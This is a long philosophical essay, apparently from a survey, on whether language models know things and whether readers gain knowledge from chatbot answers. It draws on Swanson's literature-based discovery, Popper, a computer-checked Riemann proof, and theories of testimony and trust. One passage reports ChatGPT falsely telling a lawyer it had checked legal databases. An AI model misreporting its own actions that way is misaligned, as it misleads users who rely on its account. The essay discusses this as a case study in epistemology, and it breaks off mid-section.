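In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract sharply. He had examined no patients and run no experiments. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for making such connections, he searched for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then looked for articles about these properties of blood whose titles did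 not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, also tended to clump together in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduced the clumping.

Before 1986, specialists in one field had evidence about the blood of Raynaud's patients, and specialists in another had evidence about what fish oil does to blood. Nobody had published the idea of treating Raynaud's with fish oil. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of each other. Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

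Making the connection allowed anyone who followed the argument to know that the published evidence gave a reason to test fish oil on Raynaud's patients. Nobody yet knew whether it would help them. Viscous blood might have been a side effect of the disease rather than a cause of the attacks, or the effect of fish oil might have been too small to matter.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah then tested the idea in a clinical trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which. Fish oil improved patients' tolerance of cold and delayed the contraction of their blood vessels, but only in those with primary Raynaud's, which isn't caused by another disease. The articles Swanson combined could not have revealed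 that limit. The trial gave doctors good evidence that fish oil has an effect, but it was too small to settle how large the effect is.

Swanson took the trial as support for the view that separate but logically related literatures are "potential sources of new knowledge". The word "potential" is accurate, and it would be equally accurate if a language model had produced the hypothesis from the same articles in 1985, because doctors would have had the same argument, with the same gaps, and the same reason to run a trial.

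### Knowledge without a knower

The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended the idea that knowledge can exist without anyone having it, although the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" sounds like a contradiction. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) distinguishes subjective knowledge, which is a state of mind or a disposition to act, from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. For Popper, objective knowledge is "knowledge without a knower", and it exists in books and libraries whatever anyone believes.

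Popper supported this with two thought experiments. In both, people lose all their machines and everything they have learned, including how to make and use tools. In one, the libraries survive and people can still learn from them, so civilisation eventually recovers. In the other, the libraries are gone too, and recovery takes many thousands of years. The comparison shows how much libraries matter, but not that an unread library contains knowledge, because the survivors recover by reading.

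Popper gave an example closer to the present question, in which a computer calculates and prints logarithm tables to 50 decimal places. Libraries buy the tables, but many of the figures are never read. Popper held that each figure is still objective knowledge.

Critics object that an unread book is only paper with black spots on it, and so at most potential knowledge. Popper replied that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and a book is still a book even if nobody ever reads it. He conceded that somebody must be able to understand it in principle. Critics can reply that this concedes their point, since the ability to be understood is exactly what they mean by "potential". The remaining disagreement is mostly about a word, and Popper said it was of no interest whether he was entitled to use it.

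A bigger difficulty in applying Popper's view to language models is that his objective knowledge can be false. His library contains mistaken theories along with correct ones, and an invented court case would belong there as much as the location of Koraku-en. To call a model's text knowledge in this sense is to say very little in its favour. The logarithm tables deserve more trust, but only because the computer calculated every figure by a rule that gives the right digits. A reader therefore has good reason to rely on a page of the tables that nobody has seen before, but doesn't have the same assurance about a page of unchecked text from a language model.

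Popper thought that objective knowledge grows when people propose theories and then eliminate the errors in them. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) objects that he never reconciled the independence of this knowledge with the creative part critical people play in its growth. The fish oil case supports the objection, because the relevant articles sat in libraries until Swanson asked what connected them and the doctors tested the answer. The critic may not always have to be a person, though, since a program can now find the errors in a proof.

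### Libraries, markets and models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also locate information outside any single mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare language models with cultural technologies such as writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise information. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. In their view, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

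The comparison with markets is more useful for understanding synthesis. The price of wheat depends on what farmers, bakers and shippers know about their own affairs, but none of them could have worked it out alone. A model's output could likewise contain something that no contributor to its training text wrote, even if the model knows nothing. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models might find patterns across different fields that no individual has seen, as Swanson did across two fields.

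They also stress that these summaries lose information and can mislead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble was building. Similarly, a pattern a model extracts from millions of documents may be real or reflect what the documents leave out.

Two of their claims about models now look too strong. They say that models have no conception of truth and falsity, but researchers have found internal signals that partly separate recalled facts from invented ones. They also expect models to be least accurate in rare or entirely novel situations. That is reasonable for a system that learns only to match text, but many models now also train on problems with checkable answers, and some have solved problems that were open for decades. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up to the article, argues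 that it is a category error to treat models as self-motivated agents in the making. Even if that is right, it bears on whether a model can know things and does not settle whether its text can be good evidence. A market price, for example, can be good evidence about the harvest even though the market does not know anything.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

There is now a famous example of the proved answer, a theorem with a computer-checked proof. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. These zeros are certain inputs at which the function's value is zero. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any given size can't stray far from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier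 (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The code was about 17 million lines long.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users build on. The communities had established four things:

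1. **The statement is right.** Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's version.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

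The first of these depends on human judgment. A program can confirm that two formal statements are identical, but people have to decide whether the statement expresses what Riemann meant. A valid proof of a slightly different statement would pass the last check even though it proved the wrong thing. The formal statement was written before the proof, which helps. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported adding it to Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

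*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that Lean users normally accept. Rubinstein also listed the published results that the proof uses. So the proof is a synthesis, because it combines earlier theorems into a conclusion that none of them contains. Most mathematical proofs do the same, and this isn't generally considered a defect.

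If the proof is valid, it was valid before anyone ran a checker, but the checking gave mathematicians a reason to accept it. They had long expected the hypothesis to be true, and its wording did not need to change. Without the checks, 17 million lines from a language model would have given them little more than they had before, because a model can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake.

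### Who knows the theorem

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 basic cases and checked them with a computer, in far more steps than a person could follow.

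Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this had brought experiment into mathematics. Mathematicians can usually survey a proof, meaning they can go through it and see that it works. Here they had to trust the computer and its program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem only from experience. *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quotes Paul Teller's 1980 reply that people need to survey a proof to verify it, but a proof that nobody can survey is still a proof.

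In 1998 Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko about the kind of knowledge involved. Burge compared the computer with memory. A mathematician working through a long argument may rely on her memory of having proved a step yesterday. Her reason for accepting the step is the proof, which her memory preserves, rather than an experiment on her brain. Burge thought that a computer can extend reasoning in the same way when it carries out steps that its users understand. They may accept the result without gathering evidence that the machine is reliable, as long as they have no reason to doubt it.

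This argument does not cover Claude's search for the proof, because nobody can follow the workings of a large neural network as Appel and Haken could follow their program. It applies much better to a proof checker, which goes through the proof one step at a time by rules that people understand. On Burge's view, then, mathematicians can know the theorem by reasoning alone, even though they cannot follow how Claude found the proof. A supporter of Tymoczko can point out that the Lean community took precautions against faulty equipment by running several checkers on many machines, and on an inert copy of the proof in case the original code was malicious. But mathematicians also check each other's work for slips, and few people conclude from this that ordinary proofs are experiments. Either way, the people who carried out and understood the checks know that the theorem is true.

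They do not necessarily understand why it is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems, but the November 22 draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. The certification also left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to future work.

Whether Claude knows the theorem depends on the conditions that earlier sections examined. The proof removes most doubts about luck and reasons, but not those about belief. It is also hard in practice to say who or what the knower would be, because a proof of 17 million lines is almost certainly too long to fit in one conversation, so probably no single instance of Claude had the whole argument available at once. The human mathematicians are in much the same position, and they rely on the checkers to confirm that the parts of the argument fit together.

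### An enzyme system with an unknown function

No program can check a claim about biology the way Lean checks a proof. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. A long series of DNA repeats lies next to the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

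*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and produced 19 reports for people to review. In one session, an agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noted that it had spotted a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting this, it counted the repeats and checked whether anyone had already described something similar.

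This was not mainly a synthesis of what people had written. The database records DNA and proteins, and the agent found the repeats in the DNA itself, so the finding is more like the birdwatcher's heron than like Swanson's hypothesis. The claims people might make about the system have very different standing:

| Claim | Support in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A series of repeats lies next to the enzyme's gene. | The DNA sequences |
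| The repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. | Laboratory tests |
| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs. | Not yet shown |
| The system has a particular function in the virus. | None, because the function was still unknown |

"CRISPR-like" therefore describes only the system's layout, not what it can do. It would be easy to write a fluent article that calls the system a new gene-editing tool because of this resemblance, but the evidence doesn't support that claim.

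There was also a dispute about whose discovery it was. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said the company's scientists had given only high-level direction. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that one of the team's experts said the finding matched their work. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that this expert, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

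In the company's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that internal signals in the model responded to repeated DNA. This is some evidence that the model detected the pattern in the data, and it helps explain how the agent found the repeats, but it does not settle how much people had steered the search towards them. The dispute affects who deserves credit but has little bearing on whether the repeats exist. If two groups found them independently, each finding makes the other more credible.

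### A conclusion that no source supports

Swanson's method can produce nonsense from sources that are all correct. *MKEM*, a paper on automating the method, notes that a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" can be largely formal, regardless of what the letters stand for. Such chains are very common. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program took the things that the medical literature linked indirectly to Raynaud's and ranked them by how many connections they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. A shared connection is therefore a reason to look more closely, but usually not a strong one.

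Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat dehydration. The chatbot finds one article reporting that dehydration makes blood more viscous and another reporting that fish oil makes it less viscous, so it recommends fish oil and links to both articles. The argument has the same form as Swanson's, but viscous blood is a result of dehydration, and making it less viscous does not replace the missing water. A reader who checks the articles will find the facts that the chatbot reported, but neither article gives a reason to treat dehydration with fish oil.

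## Whether readers can gain knowledge from a model's answers

A reader who asks a chatbot how to treat dehydration wants to know what to do, and probably doesn't care whether the chatbot knows anything. People learn most of what they know about medicine, history and distant places from what others say or write. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone that something is so as a way of passing on knowledge. Testimony normally comes from someone who knows, so it is unclear whether a reader can learn anything this way from a system that may know nothing.

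### Must the speaker know?

Many philosophers have accepted some version of the transmission principle. For a speaker S, a hearer H and a claim p:

H knows p on the basis of S's testimony only if S knows p.

On this view, a speaker can pass on knowledge by testimony only if they have it themselves. If that is true and models know nothing, a tourist cannot learn by testimony from a chatbot that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama. She might still learn it from the chatbot in another way, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer.

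Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a schoolteacher who believes for religious reasons that evolution never happened. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence is against her, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. They seem to know this, but Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. Someone who agrees with Colin Radford that knowledge doesn't require belief could say that Stella does know it. But that defence of the principle gives up one of the main reasons for denying that models know things.

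Lackey concludes that the speaker's words matter more than her state of mind. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, notes that Lackey requires the testimony to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know. Defenders of transmission can reply that the children's knowledge comes from the biologists behind the textbook and that Stella merely passes it on. They can then weaken the principle to require only that someone earlier in the chain knows. The recalled answer about Koraku-en would meet this weaker requirement, because the people who wrote the guidebooks knew where the garden was.

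Peter Graham devised a harder case. A teacher like Stella finds a new fossil and, applying the science she was taught but does not believe, correctly tells her pupils what it shows. Nobody knew this before, so nobody could have passed it on to her. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, is similar because nobody knew it was true before the proof. But mathematicians accepted the proof because proof checkers had verified every step, so a defender of the principle can say that they did not learn the theorem from Claude's testimony.

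A model could take Stella's place on some questions. Like her lessons, its answers about famous gardens follow what informed people have written, whether or not it believes them. But Stella also understands what she teaches and has decided to keep to the evidence. If a pupil asked about a fossil she had never heard of, she would presumably say that she didn't know, whereas a model might make up an answer. If Lackey is right, the children could learn from a model only where its answers are reliable. If they also need a teacher who takes responsibility for the lesson, a model may not be able to replace Stella at all.

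### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

On the simplest account, a chatbot's answers are testimony like anyone else's. Iizuka compares asking a friend who the 39th president of the United States was with asking ChatGPT. Both reply that it was Jimmy Carter, and the person who asked comes to believe it in much the same way. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, adds that people argue with chatbots and accept their corrections. We never ask whether a thermometer is honest, only whether it is accurate. But how people treat chatbots is evidence more about people's attitudes than about chatbots, since people also get angry at printers.

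*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives better reasons to take the idea seriously. Being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and it helps explain why people keep using chatbots. Chatbots also seem to use words to do different things, since a false sentence is an error in reply to a factual question but not in a short story. If a user objects to a claim, a chatbot can usually explain it, defend it or take it back, as we expect of a person who has asserted something.

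The main objection is that testimony needs a speaker who asserts things, and chatbots may be unable to do so. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, which a model trained for correctness may do. Others must also be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, this second requirement has three parts:

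1. The audience keeps track of how credible the asserter is.
2. The asserter is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that today's chatbots fail the third condition, because there is little reason to think they are conscious or care about anything. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. This thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything.

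The thermometer example shows that the first two conditions are not enough, but it doesn't show that the third is what's missing. A thermometer also can't explain a reading or answer a question about it, whereas a chatbot can do both. People can also assert things when they have no credibility left to protect. A dying witness who names her attacker makes an assertion, even if she will never speak to anyone again. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she is still the kind of being for whom things can go badly.

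Williams and Bayne suggest a middle position. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today has not quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she is developing the ability to do so. They call this "proto-assertion" and think that chatbots do something similar, with a different mix of abilities. This is plausible if assertion comes in degrees. They acknowledge the worry that their account might also apply to the self-cleaning thermometer.

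Another suggestion is that the company behind a chatbot makes the assertions and the chatbot only delivers them. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his young daughter to the shop to ask for flour but is himself responsible for the request. The comparison fits a police department that has software issue its traffic fines, but it fits a general chatbot poorly, because nobody at the company has seen the answer about Koraku-en or decided to endorse it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we have to attribute the speech to chatbots themselves to make sense of our dealings with them, so we should either broaden our idea of responsibility or accept that chatbots do not really speak.

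A reader can learn from words that nobody asserts. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine produced one still has good reason to believe it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes the category "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine generates without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer much like a person's. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that new categories like this one do little to answer the important questions, such as when we should rely on a machine. Bell would keep the ordinary concept of testimony and treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses when this helps us reason about them.

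The dispute over assertion does affect one reason readers might have for believing a chatbot. On some theories, a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker partly because the speaker vouches for the claim and accepts the blame if it is wrong. If a chatbot can't vouch for anything, its readers need some other reason to believe it, such as a record of being right.

### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

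Another account treats a chatbot as an instrument. Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some proper basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work or heard from others that it does. The user need not think the instrument knows or asserts anything. The account works best for systems with a narrow job. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of an online shop whose website lists a product as out of stock. He believes the listing, and although it could be wrong, he needs nothing more for everyday purposes.

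Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so by Sosa's standard no instrument could justify a belief. Iizuka makes the good point in reply that someone who glances at a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 normally comes to believe it is about 1:55, and the clock is accurate enough to justify that belief.

The stronger objection is that a thermometer measures only one thing, and people know roughly how far wrong it can be. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its reliability varies from question to question. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 one of them asked both Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google answered 1503 and ChatGPT answered 1802. ChatGPT was wrong by about three centuries, but a reader who did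 not know when Leonardo lived could not have told that from the answer itself.

A defender of the instrument account can accept this and say that a chatbot combines many instruments, some good and some bad. The reader then needs grounds for trusting the one she is using. Seeing a chatbot convert miles into kilometres correctly a hundred times gives her little reason to rely on it for case law.

Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by how the reader takes the words instead of by what produced the words. A reader who simply accepts a chatbot's statement that Koraku-en is in Okayama is treating the chatbot as a witness. If she thinks "it usually gets famous places right, so probably Okayama", she is treating it as an instrument. People also treat each other as instruments, for example when they add twenty minutes to an optimistic friend's estimated arrival time.

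### Learning from make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because nothing that produced it had intentions or followed the conventions of a language. Mallory argues that the millions of people who find meaning in it are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character that says things, so they are not deluded.

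The account draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which an object becomes a prop when its features determine what players in a game of make-believe should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, even if the farmer who grew the banana never intended that. Such games can teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is.

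Mallory's best example is the pocket calculator. It doesn't understand numbers or wish to communicate, but to use it we have to read the marks on its screen as numerals, as if it were answering us. We learn the answers to sums this way, and nobody thinks that people who use calculators are confused. Mallory says the same about Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched Weizenbaum build ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the 1960s, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at the theatre.

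The main objection is that make-believe can't explain why a reader is right to believe what she reads. People can play the same game with a Ouija board, and it teaches them nothing about the world. Mallory recognises this and says that what we can learn from a chatbot depends on how it works and what text it learned from. So when a reader has good reason to believe a chatbot, the reason is its reliability, much as on the instrument account. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats a chatbot as different from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop, when it seems much closer than a calculator to being a real speaker. The account is also less attractive if names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the people who used them before, since readers would not need to pretend that "Okayama" refers to a city.

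### How much a careful reader can add

A reader can do better than her source if she is good at spotting its mistakes. Iizuka shows this with a simple model. Suppose a chatbot's claims are true with probability a, and a reader judges correctly with probability b, accepting true claims and ignoring false ones. The probability that a claim she accepts is true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims she accepts will be true. If she judges correctly only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 78%. At 50%, which is no better than guessing, it stays at 60%. Iizuka does not claim that real readers are this good. People have to judge truth by indirect signs, and signs that work for human speakers may not work for machines.

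Magnus examines five signs that people use to judge claims online and argues that they often fail for chatbots:

| What the reader checks | Why it helps with people | What goes wrong with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Respected sources usually care about being right. | A chatbot has no concern for truth, so it cannot be an authority. |
| Expert style | People tend to learn a subject's facts along with its vocabulary. | A model can produce the vocabulary without the facts. |
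| Plausibility | A sincere and plausible claim is often true. | A plausible claim may be a guess that looks like a statement of fact. |
| Accuracy on what the reader already knows | A source is unlikely to become unreliable exactly where the reader's own knowledge ends. | Accuracy on one topic says little about the next. |
| Agreement between sources | Separate sources seldom make the same mistake. | Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little. |

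Magnus tested the fourth check on a thesis in the philosophy of science that he had named after James, Rudner and Douglas. Only a handful of papers use the name. ChatGPT explained the well-known argument behind the thesis well, but then attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew the argument and used it to test ChatGPT would have trusted this wrong attribution. Plausibility still helped here, since anyone can see that a thesis named after Rudner and Douglas is unlikely to come from Popper and Lewis. In 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do, and a judge fined him and a colleague.

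People also use a speaker's hesitation to judge how reliable an answer is. A friend who says "Okayama, I think" is warning the listener that the answer may be wrong. Magnus argues that how timid or confident a chatbot's wording is has no connection to how well supported its claim is. That was a fair warning about the models of 2023, and some later models still expressed near certainty in wrong answers to very hard questions. But it is too strong as a general claim, because developers can train a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. Readers still can't tell from the words "I'm fairly sure" whether a particular model has had such training.

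Magnus is also too pessimistic about asking the same question again. In the base models Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the answers that came up most often were the most likely to be right, so agreement between separate runs can be informative. Comparing runs does not expose a mistake the model learned from its training text, since the model will repeat it every time. Asking again in the same conversation does not help either, because the first answer influences the second.

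Wikipedia raised these worries before chatbots did. In 2006 a *New York Times* writer asked whether readers could trust a Wikipedia article without knowing who wrote it. Magnus thinks that people partly got used to Wikipedia, but that its editors also adopted policies that made it harder to add false information. He could not see what the equivalent would be for chatbots. Links to sources are a partial answer, because they let a reader apply the usual checks to the linked page instead of the chatbot. They help only if she opens the page and it supports the claim.

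### An informant that people can recognise

Edward Craig's 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature* explains why recognisable signs are so important. Craig argues that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. If villagers want to know whether a flood is coming, someone among them must have the right answer, and the others must be able to tell whom to ask. A woman who has just come down from the hill is a good informant because everyone saw her up there. A man who is always right about floods is no use to them if nobody can distinguish him from a villager who makes things up.

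A model can be like that man. It may be right nearly every time about famous gardens and wrong half the time about obscure ones, with the same wording in both cases. Researchers have found signals inside some models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but readers see only the text. If the chatbot declined to answer when these signals indicated an unfamiliar name, or marked those answers as uncertain, readers could better judge which answers to trust. That could make the model a better informant in Craig's sense without it learning any more facts.

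In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) apply Craig's idea to AI systems used in fields such as law and medicine. They argue that people need "epistemic access" to an answer before they are justified in relying on it. Users must be able to see which evidence supports which claim, inspect how the system found that evidence, and challenge the result. They say a list of links is not enough if the user can't tell whether the links support the claim. They also require the system to make its limits clear and to respect its users' own knowledge.

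This goes well beyond what Craig requires. Stella's pupils can't inspect the evidence for evolution, and a stranger who asks the way to the station can't inspect the local's memory, but both seem to learn something. If knowledge required epistemic access, much of what people learn from each other wouldn't count. Epistemic access makes more sense as a standard for professional work, where a lawyer's client has a right to expect more than a sincere belief that the case exists.

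### The practice around the model

If readers need access to evidence, then whether they learn anything depends on more than the model. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, argue that the thing to assess is the whole practice in which people produce and use generated text:

prompt → model and tools → text → interpretation → checking → use → consequences and responsibility

Cabitza and Colombo are replying to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who compare how a person forms a judgment with how a model generates text. They accept that fluent answers can take the place of judgment, but they think the comparison is unfair because the person has the benefit of education, colleagues and institutions, while the model is considered alone. People are often bad at reasoning by themselves too, and they rely on written records, peer review and repeated experiments to catch their mistakes. Astronomers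 learn a great deal by using a telescope properly, even though it doesn't see as they do.

Cabitza and Colombo compare two clinicians who use the same model. The first asks it a question directly. The second uses it within a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must also verify and sign for each claim before it goes into the patient's record. The model may generate both answers in the same way, but the second clinician can trace a claim to its source, and it is clear who is responsible for the claim.

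This example is strong evidence that facts about the model alone cannot settle whether someone who uses it gains knowledge. The first clinician may still know the answer without a guideline on the screen if the model is highly reliable on her question and she has good reason to think so, just as she could by asking a well-informed colleague. The second arrangement can also fail to give the clinician knowledge if she signs without reading. The more thoroughly she checks, the more her knowledge depends on the guideline rather than the model.

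### The garden, with and without a map

Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot where Koraku-en is, reads that it is in Okayama, and books a train without checking. Her belief is true, and it rests on the chatbot's answer and whatever reason she has to trust it. If the chatbot is reliable about famous gardens and would hardly ever name the wrong city for this one, a reliabilist can say that she now knows where the garden is. Lackey can agree, provided that the tourist has some reason to trust the chatbot and has ignored no warning signs, although Lackey reserves the word "testimony" for what people say.

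That reason might be a good one if, perhaps, she has asked this chatbot about dozens of well-known sights and then found them where its answers placed them. But if she would believe any chatbot's answer to any question, an internalist will say that she was lucky in her choice of question, because she would have accepted an invented court case just as readily. An externalist may still credit her with knowledge, depending on whether her method is "believing this chatbot about famous places" or "believing chatbots". Even if she doesn't know that the answer is correct, she has learned that the chatbot answered "Okayama", so she knows where to look.

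Now suppose she opens a printed map of Okayama before booking and finds Koraku-en beside the river. She knows where the garden is, and her belief rests on the map, her ability to read it, and the work of the people who made it. Her knowledge no longer depends on whether the chatbot knew anything, asserted anything or was any good at geography. The chatbot's answer saved her some time, as a friend's hunch might have, but if it had said Kyoto, she would have searched a map of Kyoto, failed to find the garden and looked elsewhere.

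A tourist can check a chatbot's answer about a garden only if her source is independent of the chatbot and she looks up the right garden. A travel website that copied its text from a chatbot would add almost no evidence. If she types "Korakuen" into a map app, she may find Koishikawa Korakuen in Tokyo instead and wrongly conclude that the chatbot made a mistake.

Checking also gives her a better basis for relying on the chatbot next time. After twenty such checks on famous gardens, she has the kind of evidence Sosa asks for, and she may reasonably accept the twenty-first answer without checking a map. She still has very little reason to accept what the chatbot tells her about a private garden that opened last month.

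## What people infer from fluent answers

A chatbot describes a famous garden and one that opened last month in the same even tone, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to trust the first answer more. In December 2025, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that language models make it easy to skip this step. They think plausibility is replacing evaluation, which gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", and they call this condition Epistemia.

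### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their claim on seven differences between how people and models reach a judgment:

- **Grounding:** people start from perception and social life, and models start from text.
- **Parsing:** people make out objects and intentions in a situation, and models split text into tokens.
- **Experience:** people use memories, concepts and an intuitive sense of how things behave, and models use statistical associations.
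- **Motivation:** people have emotions and goals, and models have none of their own.
- **Causality:** people reason about causes, and models follow correlations.
- **Metacognition:** people notice when they are unsure and can hold back, and models must always produce an answer.
- **Value:** people's judgments reflect what they care about and have consequences for them, and models' judgments do not.

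This list is open to Cabitza and Colombo's objection that the person has outside help and the model has none. The point about metacognition also leaves out models that decline to answer.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that more accurate models would not solve the problem, because the main harm is that users skip evaluation. A search engine returns documents that the user has to choose among and judge, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, which can hide disagreements between sources. Someone who simply accepts that answer has not evaluated it, even if it is true. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, since people have less reason to question a more convincing answer.

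Researchers can test part of this claim by studying whether people treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, whether they check less when they get an answer instead of a list of links, and whether their trust grows faster than models' accuracy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report no new experiments, but they cite older ones on the first question. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible. In a later experiment, people believed a very confident eyewitness more than a cautious one. They began to discount confidence that did not match accuracy only with experience.

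Other parts are conceptual. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Epistemia is not automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because that term assumes a system that could deserve trust. They think language models cannot deserve trust because models have no beliefs. But a driver who follows a navigation system into a lake and a reader who copies a chatbot's mistake may be doing the same thing. No experiment on users could tell automation bias from Epistemia, because the difference depends on the disputed claim that models have no beliefs.

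Calling it harmful to accept a true answer without evaluating it is also a value judgment. People accept boiling points from reference books this way, and few would call that harmful. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that an editor has already evaluated the boiling points, but the people who wrote about Koraku-en did the same for what a model recalls about the garden.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

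In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well readers can judge an answer by its wording. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

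They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

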